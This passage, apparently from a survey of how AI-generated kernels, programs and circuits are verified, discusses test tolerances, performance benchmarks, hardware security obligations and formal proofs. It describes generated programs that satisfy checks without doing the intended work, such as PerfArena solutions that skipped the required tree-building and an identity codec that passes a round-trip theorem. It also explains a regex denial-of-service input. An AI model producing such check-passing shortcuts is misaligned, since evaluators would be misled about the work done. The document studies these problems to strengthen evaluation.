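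PyTorch's default tolerances, by contrast, rejected 24% of runs of correct Liger kernels. Often the error was in the reference. In one case, the exact answer was about 0.00146491 and the kernel returned 0.00146484, but the 16-bit PyTorch reference returned 0.0018158, 24% too high.

The right tolerance also depends on the input. For one normalization kernel, the smallest tolerance that accepted every correct run was 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows of very small numbers. Any fixed tolerance between these values rejects some correct runs on the rows of small numbers. A tolerance of 0.125 accepts every correct run but allows errors 20 times larger than necessary on ordinary inputs.

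### A separate tolerance for every number

Shi's tool, numoracle, released in October 2026, calculates an error limit for each number in the output. The developer writes the intended formula and marks where a correct kernel rounds and to which format, but does not specify the order of additions. The tool evaluates the formula in 64-bit arithmetic on the test input and works out how large the rounding errors could have become at each step. A kernel passes only if every number in its output is within its limit.

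This requires tracking which errors are shared. Suppose a kernel rounds 1 + 3/512 to bf16, which changes it by 1/512, then multiplies each of 4,096 ones by the rounded value and adds the products. The same error enters the sum 4,096 times, so the total is off by exactly 8. A tolerance that treated the errors as independent would be only 1.42 and would reject this correct kernel. Numoracle sets the tolerance at 17.1, which covers the error.

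Shi compared the tool with several fixed rules, including a formula proposed at AMD, on correct Liger kernels and on 53 copies with deliberate faults.

| Rule | Correct runs rejected | Faulty kernels caught, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's defaults | 24.0% | 40 |
| AMD's formula | 3.3% | 30 |
| Both tolerances at 0.01 | 0.2% | 26 |
| Numoracle | 0% | 50 |

Shi tried 400 settings for the fixed tolerances. The settings that rejected at most 1% of correct runs on every kind of Liger input caught at most 31 of the 53. On rows of numbers near 1,000 with a spread of about 1, much like the variance example, tolerances tuned in advance rejected 30% of correct runs. Numoracle rejected none, though its final version gave no verdict on 270 of 3,600 runs.

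Shi calls the tolerances sound, meaning that the tool wrongly rejects at most one kernel call in a million, provided that rounding errors average out to zero and the hardware is as accurate as assumed. A stricter mode drops the assumption about rounding errors, but its tolerances are wider. For one historical bug, it missed 20 test cases that the normal mode caught.

Better tolerances can't expose a fault that the test inputs don't reveal. If a correct kernel could have produced the same output as a faulty one, a rule that accepts every correct kernel must accept the faulty one too. Some of the faulty normalization kernels had the small constant in the wrong place. Numoracle missed this error on ordinary inputs, where it changes the result by about one part in a million, but caught every case on rows whose average square is close to the constant, where the result changes by orders of magnitude.

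### Testing before timing

A search for fast kernels can include harder inputs in its gate. Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *AutoKernel*, describe an AI agent that edits a kernel, tests it and keeps the change if the kernel is more than 1% faster. It can try 300 to 400 versions overnight. The system measures speed only after a kernel has passed five stages:

1. One run on a small input, to catch crashes and gross errors.
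2. Eight to ten shapes in three number formats.
3. Numerically difficult inputs, such as rows with almost no variance for a normalization kernel.
4. Three runs on the same input, which must give identical bits.
5. Awkward sizes such as 1,023 and 4,097.

The fifth stage targets bugs like the softmax padding error, and the third could expose the faster variance formula if the nearly constant rows are far from zero. The tolerances are still fixed, at 0.01 or 0.02 for the 16-bit formats and 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers. But an all-zero softmax would fail on short rows in 32-bit arithmetic. In a row of 128 entries, for example, the correct values average 0.008, well above the tolerance. All five stages together run in about 30 seconds, a third of the time each attempt takes.

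Passing such checks can require a slower kernel. An Amazon system whose kernels led three public leaderboards in November 2026 also tests them on extra shapes and extreme values. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fastest kernel for one task worked on every shape but produced numbers too large for its 16-bit format when the inputs were extreme. The team replaced it with a more robust kernel, and the speedup on that task fell from 1.62 to about 0.48. The median kernel in this project is about 7,000 lines long, so people could not realistically have found such faults by reading the code.

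### Proofs without a tolerance

RESOLVE, the system that found the two empty kernels, avoids tolerances altogether. It checks a kernel in three steps:

1. It runs the kernel repeatedly on the same input and inserts small delays. If any bit of the result changes, the threads may be interfering with one another, and the kernel fails.
2. If the kernel and the reference give different bits, an AI agent rewrites each as a simpler program with as little parallelism as possible. Each rewrite must match its original bit for bit on every test.
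3. AI agents translate the simpler programs into a language for formal proofs and prove that both compute the same formula over the real numbers. A proof checker verifies the result.

Of the 100 kernels, 15 matched the reference exactly and needed no proof. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues took 14 others through the whole process and proved 11 of them equivalent to the reference. The process took a median of 143 minutes per kernel, so it is better suited to checking final candidates than every attempt in a search. The proof covers the simplified programs, and only tests connect these to the original code.

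Two of the three failures involved instructions that the proof language does not yet support. In the third, the kernel computed the sigmoid function by approximating the exponential with a short Taylor polynomial. The two are different functions over the real numbers, so RESOLVE cannot prove them equivalent, however small the difference. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on how much error its users can accept, which cannot be expressed in the proof.

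Proofs over the real numbers ignore rounding errors, so they can also let faulty kernels pass. Similarly, Strassen's scheme satisfies the Brent equations however large its rounding errors are. The two variance formulas are equal over the real numbers, so RESOLVE could certify a kernel that returns 0 when the true variance is 1. Numoracle could reject that kernel, but only if the developer's reference uses the safe formula and someone tests the kernel on numbers far from zero.

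## Correct programs whose running time or memory grows too fast

The faulty kernels in the previous section returned a wrong number for some input. A program can also return the right answer for every input and still be useless, because it takes too long or needs too much memory. This function reports whether a list contains any item twice:

```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
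        for j in range(i):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

If the list has no duplicates, the function compares every pair, as insertion sort does with a reversed list. That is 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 items and about 5 × 10¹¹ for a million. A faster version keeps a set of the items seen so far and looks up each new item in it, so a million items need a million lookups. Both versions would pass a test on short lists, as would the two sorting functions.

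Memory use can grow the same way. Suppose a third version first builds a list of all the pairs and then searches it. At 8 bytes a pair, the list takes 4 megabytes for 1,000 items and 4 terabytes for a million.

### A worst case that ordinary inputs hide

Two inputs of the same size can also take very different amounts of time to process. Many programs check text with regular expressions, which describe patterns. The expression `(a+)+$` matches one or more groups, each made of one or more *a*s, at the end of the text.

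A common kind of matcher works by backtracking. It tries one way of fitting the pattern to the text, and if that fails, it returns to its last choice and tries another. On `aaa`, the first group takes all three letters, the text ends, and the match succeeds at once. On `aaab`, the *b* prevents any match, but a simple matcher still tries all four ways to group the *a*s: `aaa`, `aa|a`, `a|aa` and `a|a|a`.

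A run of *n* letters has *n* − 1 gaps, and each gap may or may not separate two groups, so there are 2^(*n*−1) ways to divide the run. That is 512 for 10 letters and over 500 million for 30. If the matcher tries 100 million a second, 30 letters take about 5 seconds, 40 letters an hour and a half, and 50 letters 65 days.

Ordinary tests would miss this slowdown because valid inputs match immediately and random text seldom contains a long run of *a*'s followed by something else. The simpler expression `a+$` accepts the same texts, and when it starts at the first letter of a 30-letter run, it fails after 30 attempts.

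The slow expression is also a security problem. If a website applies it to a form field, an attacker can keep one of the site's processors busy for weeks by submitting 51 characters. A few such requests could make the site unavailable to everyone else in a denial-of-service attack. Santos de Moura and colleagues found a flaw with the same effect in code from several of the latest flagship models, as described earlier.

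Even the better duplicate check, which uses a set, can need a quadratic number of comparisons in the worst case. A number computed from each item, called a hash, determines where the set stores it. If an attacker can supply a million different items with the same hash, the set may have to compare each new item with all the earlier ones.

### Performance tests with six numbers

Several benchmarks time generated programs as well as checking their outputs, but many of their inputs are too small to show which code is faster. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,538 Python tasks from four such benchmarks. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one, included to show that the task leaves room for improvement. When they ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmark's own tests, the "faster" solution was measurably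 faster in only 94 tasks (6.1%).

They then compared the two solutions by hand in 308 of the remaining tasks. In 99 of these there was nothing to measure, because the solutions were identical in 15 and differed only cosmetically in the rest. The other 209 had a change that should matter, usually a better algorithm.

One of these tasks is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every triple. The faster one goes through the pairs and uses a set to check whether the number needed to make the sum zero has already appeared. A list of 1,000 numbers has about 166 million triples and half a million pairs. The longest list in the benchmark's tests had six numbers, and at that length the ordinary solution checks at most 20 triples and the faster one takes at most 14 steps.

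Le and colleagues had language models write tests with larger inputs. These tests exposed a difference on 94 or 102 of the 209 tasks, depending on which model wrote them. They missed more than half of the improvements, either because the new inputs were still too easy or because the improvements were small in practice.

Small inputs also made it hard to detect when language models had written faster code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions were measurably faster than the ordinary ones on 150 of the 1,538 tasks with the original tests, and on 680 or 698 with the larger inputs.

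A larger input can reveal that one program is faster than another even when their running times grow at the same rate. In one task, programs must find the longest stretch of text without a repeated character. The original tests used at most 10 characters, and a test with a million revealed that one of two solutions was faster. Both running times grow in proportion to the length of the text, so the longer text only made a constant-factor difference large enough to measure.

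### Speed differences among models that pass

*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, November 2026) uses problems whose solutions are known to vary in speed. The first set contains 99 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, chosen from 1,973 candidates because slow accepted submissions took many times as long as fast ones. The second set contains ten programs that need more computation, such as a simulation of the planets' orbits, from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game.

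Each of thirteen language models wrote one program per problem in each of seven programming languages. The benchmark measured only the programs that passed the correctness tests. It recorded time and energy over seven runs, and peak memory in a separate run so that tracking memory would not affect the timing. Some LeetCode solutions finish in microseconds, so the benchmark called them repeatedly for about a second.

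On the LeetCode problems, 12 of the 13 models passed more than 90% of the time. GPT-6 Astra passed most often, at 99.7%, and no other model's code was significantly faster. On problems that both solved, the other models' programs took on average between 1.14 and 1.61 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's. Grok 4.6 wrote the slowest code, even though it passed 98.4% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest pass rate, 88.5%, and its programs took 1.23 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's.

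The heavier programs produced a wider spread in speed, from 1.20 to 3.61 times as long, but pass rates on those programs ranged from 31% to 100%. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) separately compared thirteen current models and found that security and maintainability improved with a model's general capability, but efficiency did not. Kadam also reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving generated code, and only 70 measured any quality other than the one the method was meant to improve.

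Energy use in PerfArena closely followed running time, because the processor drew about the same power whichever program it ran. Peak memory hardly differed between models on the LeetCode problems. Rua and colleagues suggest that the programming language's own runtime took up most of that memory, so small inputs may be hiding differences in memory, as they do differences in speed.

PerfArena combines its measurements into one time per problem, so it does not show how running time grows with input size. A program that takes 1.6 times as long as another may do so at every size, or it may fall further behind as the input grows. LeetCode's judge also rejects programs that exceed its time or memory limits, so some of the programs with the worst growth were probably never measured.

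One of the heavier problems is meant to test how a program allocates memory by having it build many tree structures and print a checksum for them. Four programs calculated the checksums with a formula instead of building the trees. Their output was correct, and they ran 22 to 262 times faster than the fastest programs that did build the trees. Rua and colleagues excluded them from the speed rankings after a rule flagged programs that ran at least twice as fast as the median.

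Errors can also grow with the size of a run. Two of Grok 4.6's orbit simulations gave Jupiter a slightly wrong starting position. This changed the initial energy by 7 × 10⁻⁸, within the tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so both programs passed the short correctness test. After the 15 million steps of the timed run, the error had reached 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The timed runs checked only that the program exited normally, and Rua and colleagues found the error by comparing the full-size outputs separately.

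### Correct kernels that are slower than the original

GPU kernels are meant to save time, but many correct ones don't. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI methods of writing kernels on 176 tasks. Of the correct kernels, 46.6% were slower than the PyTorch code they were supposed to replace. The median speedup was 1.0008, which is almost no gain.

Repairing wrong kernels lowered the average speedup further. Over the three rounds in which GEAK, one of the methods, revises its kernels, the share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, but their average speedup fell from 1.58 to 1.44 because the newly repaired kernels were slower than those correct from the start. An error message shows where a kernel is wrong, but once the kernel passes, the test doesn't show how to make it faster. One kernel failed to compile in the first round and gave wrong results in the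 second. In the third it was correct but about 13 times slower than PyTorch, because it computed the position of every input value through a series of divisions.

Speed also depends on the chip. 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch on NVIDIA's A100, and 76% were slower on its L20. Timing kernels on one chip therefore gives weak evidence of their speed on another.

### A compiler that makes SQLite 700 times slower

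In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how 16 AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in about two weeks in early 2026. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, since the agents worked without supervision and would otherwise have solved the wrong problem. The compiler passes 99% of the cases in most compiler test suites. Carlini also asked for an optimizing compiler and gave one agent the job of making its output efficient. Even so, programs built with the compiler with every optimization on are less efficient than those built with GCC, the standard open-source compiler, with every optimization off.

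In an independent test, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) compiled the database program SQLite with GCC and Claude's compiler and ran the same 42 operations on each version. The results were identical, but the GCC version, compiled without optimization, finished in 10.3 seconds, while the version from Claude's compiler took 2 hours and 6 minutes. Turning on optimization in Claude's compiler produced the same file, byte for byte.

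| Operation | GCC, unoptimized | Claude's compiler | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 0.051 s | 0.057 s | 1.1 |
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 s | 0.113 s | 1.7 |
| Group rows and sort the groups | 1.218 s | 8.39 s | 6.9 |
| Find rows whose value is in a second table | 0.020 s | 15.5 s | 777 |
| Find rows whose value is not in a second table | 0.047 s | 7,432 s | 158,129 |

According to the author, the code is slow because it keeps nearly all its variables in memory instead of in the processor's much faster registers. In a small test, this made the code about four times slower than unoptimized GCC code. The author adds that the last query compares 100,000 rows with 10,000 others, so the slowdown compounds over a billion steps.

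That cannot be right, because if each step takes four times as long, a billion steps also take four times as long. The GCC version also cannot have taken a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, which would be 21 billion steps a second. It probably used an index, a sorted copy of the second table in which finding a value takes about 14 steps, for a total of 1.4 million.

Even if the other version compared every row with every other, it would take about 700 times as many steps, each four times slower, for a slowdown of roughly 2,900. That is far short of 158,129, and the cause remains unexplained. Running the query on tables of several sizes would at least show whether its time grows faster than in the GCC version, but the benchmark used only one size.

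### Measuring growth

A scaling test runs a program on inputs of several sizes, each usually twice the last. If the running time grows like *n*^*k* for input size *n*, each doubling multiplies it by 2^*k*, so *k* is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between successive times. For `has_duplicate`, *k* should be 2. The table shows what the test would measure if the program makes 100 million comparisons a second and takes 0.05 seconds to start.

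| Items | Time | Ratio to the previous time | Apparent *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.055 s | | |
| 2,000 | 0.070 s | 1.27 | 0.35 |
| 4,000 | 0.130 s | 1.86 | 0.89 |
| 8,000 | 0.370 s | 2.85 | 1.51 |
| 16,000 | 1.33 s | 3.59 | 1.85 |
| 32,000 | 5.17 s | 3.89 | 1.96 |

A tester who stopped at 4,000 items would conclude that the time grows more slowly than the list. To avoid this, the evaluator can fit a curve such as *c* + *an*^*k* to all the measurements, so that *c* accounts for the startup time. It can also count executed instructions instead of seconds, which removes most of the timing noise. When Rua and colleagues submitted the same programs to LeetCode's judge five times, the slowest reading was typically 1.26 times the fastest, and in one case 8.5 times.

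Fitting a curve to running times can't reliably distinguish similar growth rates. At a million items, doubling the input multiplies *n* by 2 and *n* log *n* by 2.1, a difference that is hard to detect by timing. Exponential growth is easier to recognize because the exponent *k* in a fitted *nᵏ* keeps rising as the input grows. With the regular expression `(a+)+$`, there are 32,768 times as many ways to divide 30 letters into groups as there are to divide 15.

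All of this depends on the choice of inputs. The same expression would look fast on random text of any length. An evaluator can search for bad cases by keeping the length fixed, changing the input at random, and retaining any change that makes the program take more steps. This is the same generate-and-score loop, applied to inputs instead of programs. It works well for the regular expression because each letter added to a run of *a*'s roughly doubles the work, which makes progress easy to detect. Le and colleagues recommend guided searches of this kind, since their own test-writing models sometimes missed the worst case. But a search that finds no slow input doesn't rule out slow inputs it did not try. Ruling them out requires analyzing the code. The two loops in `has_duplicate`, for example, make at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons on any list of *n* items.

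### Time and memory limits

The simplest check is a fixed time limit. Passing it shows only that the program finished the test inputs in time on the test machine. At 100 million comparisons a second, `has_duplicate` meets a one-second limit for any list of up to about 14,000 items. It would pass a test with 1,000 items and fail one with a million distinct items. A time limit is therefore evidence about growth only when the test includes inputs as large as those the program will handle in use, and the specification has to state how large those are. If the specification limits lists to 1,000 items, comparing all pairs is acceptable.

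One time limit rarely suits every programming language. On the tree-building problem, the median Python program in PerfArena took about 51 times as long as the median C++ program. A C++ program with a much worse algorithm could therefore pass under a limit loose enough for Python.

Memory limits work the same way. The version of the duplicate check that lists all pairs uses less than 1 gigabyte for up to about 16,000 items, so a 1-gigabyte limit would not catch it in a test with 1,000. Keeping the limit after acceptance also protects the rest of the machine, though a user whose input hits the limit still gets no answer. This protection matters even for a partly proved program if an input can exhaust its memory.

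A Linux size limit exposed one weakness in Claude's compiler. The 16-bit code that starts up an x86 computer must fit in 32 kilobytes. The compiler can produce correct code for this stage, but the output is more than 60 kilobytes, so the build uses GCC for that part.

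## Generated circuits that work in simulation and lack security or physical margins

Language models now write circuits as well as programs, and a flaw in a chip is harder to fix than one in a program. Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, note that a security flaw in a finished chip may need a complex workaround, firmware restrictions or a new design. Checks before manufacture therefore matter more for circuits than for most programs.

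### How an evaluator accepts a circuit

Engineers describe most digital circuits as text, in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The description specifies registers, which store values, and the logic that computes what they store next. This toy block encrypts one byte at a time:

```verilog
module toy_cipher (
    input            clk, load, start,
    input      [7:0] key_in, text_in,
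    output reg [7:0] text_out
);
    reg [7:0] key;
    always @(posedge clk) begin
        if (load)  key      <= key_in;
        if (start) text_out <= text_in ^ key;
    end
endmodule
```

The block stores a key when `load` is on and encrypts a byte with the stored key when `start` is on. The operation `^` (exclusive or) stands in for a real cipher. The two `if` statements take effect together at each clock tick, unlike lines in a program, which run one after another.

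The usual test of a generated circuit is a simulation, in which a testbench feeds the circuit inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. For an encryption circuit, the testbench might load the key 5A (in hexadecimal), encrypt 3C and check that the output is 66. Like a software test, it checks the circuit only on the inputs it includes.

Equivalence checking compares the circuit with a reference and can cover every input. A tool feeds both circuits the same inputs and adds logic that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. A solver then looks for an input that produces a 1. If it proves that none exists, the circuits compute the same function.

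The new circuit may have any flaw the reference has. It may also lack protections that do nothing in normal operation. Some chips keep two copies of an important register and raise an alarm if they differ, which can reveal an attack that disturbs the chip with a voltage spike. The copies never differ in a fault-free model, so a search for a smaller circuit could delete one and still pass.

Synthesis tools turn the Verilog description into logic gates, and an evaluator can then estimate the circuit's area, power consumption and speed. The slowest path between two registers limits the speed. For example, a signal that takes 4.8 nanoseconds to travel that path arrives in time if the clock ticks every 5 nanoseconds, but if heat slows the signal by 5%, it takes 5.04 nanoseconds and the register may store a wrong value. Simulations of the Verilog text normally ignore these delays, so designers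 run a separate timing analysis that assumes the worst permitted temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, reviewed 102 papers and found that AI-written circuits were evaluated mainly by the share that pass a functional testbench. They recommend measuring power, speed and area more often.

### A smaller circuit for Google's TPU

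The TPU circuit that AlphaEvolve rewrote to save area and power does arithmetic in the chip's matrix multiplication unit. Novikov and colleagues started from Verilog code that engineers had already heavily optimized, and AlphaEvolve found a simple change that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google adopted it for an upcoming chip.

Google has not published which bits these were, but an invented example shows how a bit can be unnecessary. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 255 × 255 = 65,025, so 256 such products add up to at most 16,646,400, which fits in 24 bits. If a circuit keeps this sum in a 32-bit register, eight of the bits are always 0, and removing them saves area without changing any result. The 24-bit register can hold the sum of up to 258 products. With 259, the sum can overflow, and the new circuit would then return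 a wrong number where the old one was right. An equivalence check that assumed at most 256 products would not detect this error.

The rewrite may have made little difference to the finished chip. According to Novikov and colleagues, synthesis tools later in the design process independently found the same saving, so the benefit was having it earlier, in the source code. They give no figures for area or power, and they describe the checks only as "robust verification methods", which could mean simulation, equivalence checking or both.

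In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, as saying that an AlphaEvolve circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it into its next-generation TPUs. They did not explain how Google had checked the circuit or say whether it was the same as the "simple" rewrite of 2025.

Outsiders can't tell from what Google has published whether anyone checked more than functional correctness. Google may well have run thorough checks without publishing them, and an arithmetic circuit is an easier case than most because mathematics defines every correct output and the circuit has no access rules to enforce.

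### Security duties missing from the specification

The toy encryption block returns the right ciphertext but leaves the key in its register. If a second program then uses the block to encrypt the byte 00 without loading its own key, the output is 5A, the first program's key. A real cipher would not reveal the key so directly, but the second program could still encrypt messages with the first program's key.

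Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, call the duty to erase the key an implicit security obligation. To define this, let *s* be the functional specification, *w* a family of weaknesses, and *O*(*w*) the set of obligations that a circuit must meet to be free of *w*. The specification is incomplete for *w* if at least one obligation in *O*(*w*) does not follow from *s*. For secrets left in reusable storage, the obligations include these:

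- Overwrite everything that held a secret before reporting that the operation is complete.
- Do the same after an error or an interruption.
- Keep leftover values off the output ports until the next write.

An encryption circuit produces the same ciphertext with or without security protections. A specification can require a protection without mentioning security, for example by requiring a buffer to read as zero after each operation.

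To measure how often models miss such obligations, the team took 98 circuits from four open-source chip projects and wrote each task in four hardware languages, making 392 tasks in total. Each task has a functional testbench and a separate security testbench. The circuits cover five families of weakness: secrets left in storage, poor isolation of shared resources, hardware features that software should not control, overlapping protected memory ranges, and registers open to users without the right privileges.

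GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Mimo-v2.5-Pro each wrote every circuit five times from specifications that left out the security obligations. Their functional pass rates ranged from 73.4% to 79.4%, and their security pass rates from 14.5% to 35.4%. MiniMax-M3 had the highest functional pass rate but passed only 20.1% of the security tests.

The team then tried two other prompts. One told the model to write a security analysis first. The other gave it the official name of the relevant weakness, such as "Sensitive Information in Resource Not Removed Before Reuse", and left it to work out what the circuit had to do. The table shows averages over the five models. The last column, calculated from the others, is the conditional vulnerability rate defined earlier for application code.

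| Prompt | Working | Secure | Working and secure | Insecure share of working circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional specification only | 76.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 75% |
| Security analysis first | 63.4% | 54.2% | 45.6% | 28% |
| Weakness named | 60.1% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16% |

So the models could often write the protection once they were prompted to consider it. Naming the weakness helped far more here than in SusVibes, perhaps because these circuits are small and self-contained rather than parts of whole software projects.

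Fewer circuits worked as a result. The toy block shows how this can happen. Clearing `key` whenever `start` is on stops the leak, but if users may load a key once and encrypt several bytes, the block combines the second byte with 00 and sends it out unencrypted. Conflicts like this may explain some of the lost functionality, though the paper does not trace individual failures under these prompts.

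The team's tool, RTL-Obliger, tries to avoid the conflict in two stages. A language model first lists the circuit's registers and operations, and fixed rules look for missing protections. The model then writes a circuit from the functional specification alone and revises it to meet specific obligations, such as clearing `key_reg` on completion. This raised the share of working and secure circuits to 61.6%. In 73% of the failures, the model had received obligations to apply, but its circuit still failed a test. The rules cover the same five families as the benchmark, so the result is limited evidence about weaknesses that nobody has written rules for.

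More rounds of functional testing did not make the circuits more secure. MAGE, a system of several AI agents, writes its own testbenches and repairs its circuits until they pass. In a single run with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, 71.9% of its circuits worked, and 7.9% both worked and were secure. The same model without agents met both criteria on 8.4% of circuits, and a variant that also wrote security tests did so on 24.2%.

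Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that leaving security out of the specification matches practice. In OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, they counted 283 countermeasures, all listed in configuration files kept separate from the functional descriptions. The functional descriptions may also mention some of these countermeasures, so the count doesn't show how many would be missing for a model that reads only those descriptions.

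The security testbenches check only output ports, and they do not cover side channels or deliberately induced faults. Other checks can examine the inside of the circuit, and Paria and colleagues combined several of them to find flaws that competition organizers had planted in versions of OpenTitan. A formal tool can try to prove that a property, such as "the key register is zero whenever the block is idle", holds for every sequence of inputs, and can give a counterexample if it fails. An information-flow tool traces where a secret can travel, which would catch a key that reaches the wrong port. For an encryption block, the designer has to exempt the ciphertext, which is meant to depend on the key. As with most of the timing checks for software, someone has to state the property or label the secret first.

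### Accelerators for post-quantum signatures

The functional tests also do not check for timing leaks. In *Accelerating Post-Quantum Cryptography via LLM-Driven Hardware-Software Co-Design*, Liao, Adegbija and Lysecky (2026) used ChatGPT-4o to design circuits for FALCON, a quantum-resistant signature scheme that NIST has selected as a standard. The circuits run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a reconfigurable chip, and speed up four arithmetic functions from key generation, the step that creates the private key. Each took about 15 to 20 rounds of writing, testing and correction, with human guidance.

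The baseline was a set of circuits that a conventional tool had compiled from C code. ChatGPT-4o's best result was 2.6 times as fast, taking 692 nanoseconds where the conventional circuit took 1,782. But the conventional circuit was a weak baseline for that function, because ordinary software on the board's processor took only 1,288 nanoseconds. On the other functions, the generated circuits were 1.9 times, 1.3 times and about as fast as the conventional ones.

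Liao and colleagues report an average increase of 31.86% in lookup tables and flip-flops, the FPGA's basic units of logic and storage. Adding up their figures for all four functions gives a smaller increase of 11%, with 78% more flip-flops and 30% fewer lookup tables. The extra flip-flops come from deep pipelining, which divides a calculation into many short stages and stores the result of each.

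ChatGPT-4o also wrote the testbenches, so the same error in a function could appear in both the circuit and its test. The team's method includes a comparison with the reference software to guard against this, but timing had no comparable check. The team guided the model toward circuits that take a fixed number of clock cycles and avoid decisions that depend on the data. However, they describe constant-time behavior, meaning timing that does not depend on secrets, as "a design intent rather than a formally verified property".

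They report one cycle count for each function, which could mean either that the circuit has fixed latency or that it was measured on only one input. An evaluator that already simulates the circuit could count the cycles for many secrets and reject the circuit if the counts differ. This check would not detect leaks through power consumption, which can depend on the data even when the timing does not.

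### An evolved circuit that relied on its chip

An evaluator can also test a circuit on a real chip. The score then includes physical effects that a digital simulation leaves out, and a search can produce circuits that depend on them. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran such a search on an FPGA for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson 1997). The output should stay at 0 volts for one tone and 5 volts for the other.

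A designer would normally use a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided none and limited the circuit to a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one wave of the lower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

An 1,800-bit string determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbors. The search began with 50 random strings. To score a string, the system loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the difference in average output voltage between the tones. High-scoring strings were more likely to become parents of the next generation, and the system made random changes to the offspring. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

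Only 32 cells affected the final circuit's behavior, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held these unconnected cells at a constant value. He suspected that they affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Digital design treats unconnected cells as independent, so a standard simulation would not include either effect.

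Thompson then tested the circuit at different temperatures. It worked perfectly across the range the chip had been in during the search, about 31 °C give or take 5 degrees. When a 60-watt light bulb warmed the chip to 43 °C, the output for the higher tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts. When open windows on a cool evening cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for the lower tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

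The best circuit's performance also depended on its location on the chip. When Thompson loaded it into a different corner, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original corner, its best circuit performed worse, although another member of the population worked perfectly.

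As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each design under many conditions. He planned to use about ten chips from different production batches, hold them at different temperatures, and vary their supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so each evaluation would take no longer than before.

Scoring each design on ten chips instead of one would change which designs survive. Suppose design A scores 1.0 on one chip by exploiting that chip's delays, but only 0.5 on the other nine, while design B scores 0.9 on all ten. An evaluator that uses only the first chip ranks A higher, and A's descendants will probably come to depend on that chip even more. With all ten chips, A averages 0.55 and B averages 0.9, so B is more likely to become a parent. The surviving circuits may need more cells, because they can't use shortcuts that work on only one chip.

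Thompson was not certain of success, since no set of chips can cover every combination of conditions. But his first experiment gives some reason for optimism. Temperature was not part of the score, but the chip's temperature drifted over a 10-degree range during the search, and the final circuit worked throughout that range.

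## Proved programs and the properties their theorems do not state

Most software evaluators test only a sample of inputs, but a machine-checked proof covers every permitted input. Someone states a property of the program as a theorem, a person or a language model writes a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker verifies each step. An evaluator can run the checker and reject any program whose proof fails.

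A specification for the two sorting functions from the beginning could require the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Insertion sort can be proved correct by showing that each insertion keeps the list sorted and neither loses nor duplicates an item. An empty list is sorted, so the list is still sorted after any number of insertions. This proof covers lists of every length, which no set of tests can do.

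The proof is only as useful as the specification. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The full specification also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, which excludes that function. It does not limit running time, so insertion sort satisfies it even though it is slow on long lists.

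### What lean-zip's theorem permits

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks the proofs. In early 2026, Kim Morrison, who works for the organization that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, as a Lean library called lean-zip. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, a presentation from May 2026, reports about 660 Claude sessions over two months.

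Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes the work on lean-zip in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it with little human guidance. The main theorem is that compressing data with lean-zip and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original data, for any compression level and any data smaller than one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes).

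This is called a round-trip theorem, and these two functions also satisfy it:

```python
def compress(data, level):
    return data

def decompress(data):
    return data
```

An "identity codec" returns its input unchanged, so decoding recovers the original exactly but the data is not compressed. *Lean 4 Codec Proofs* includes a round-trip proof for such a codec.

De Moura reports that Claude also proved round trips for gzip and for raw DEFLATE, the compression method inside both zlib and gzip. The two identity functions above would satisfy those theorems too. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post about a later test of lean-zip, the proofs also cover Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and the CRC32 checksum. Theorems about these parts rule out the identity functions only if they tie the output to the published format.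 The tests lean-zip passed are also evidence that it behaves like zlib.

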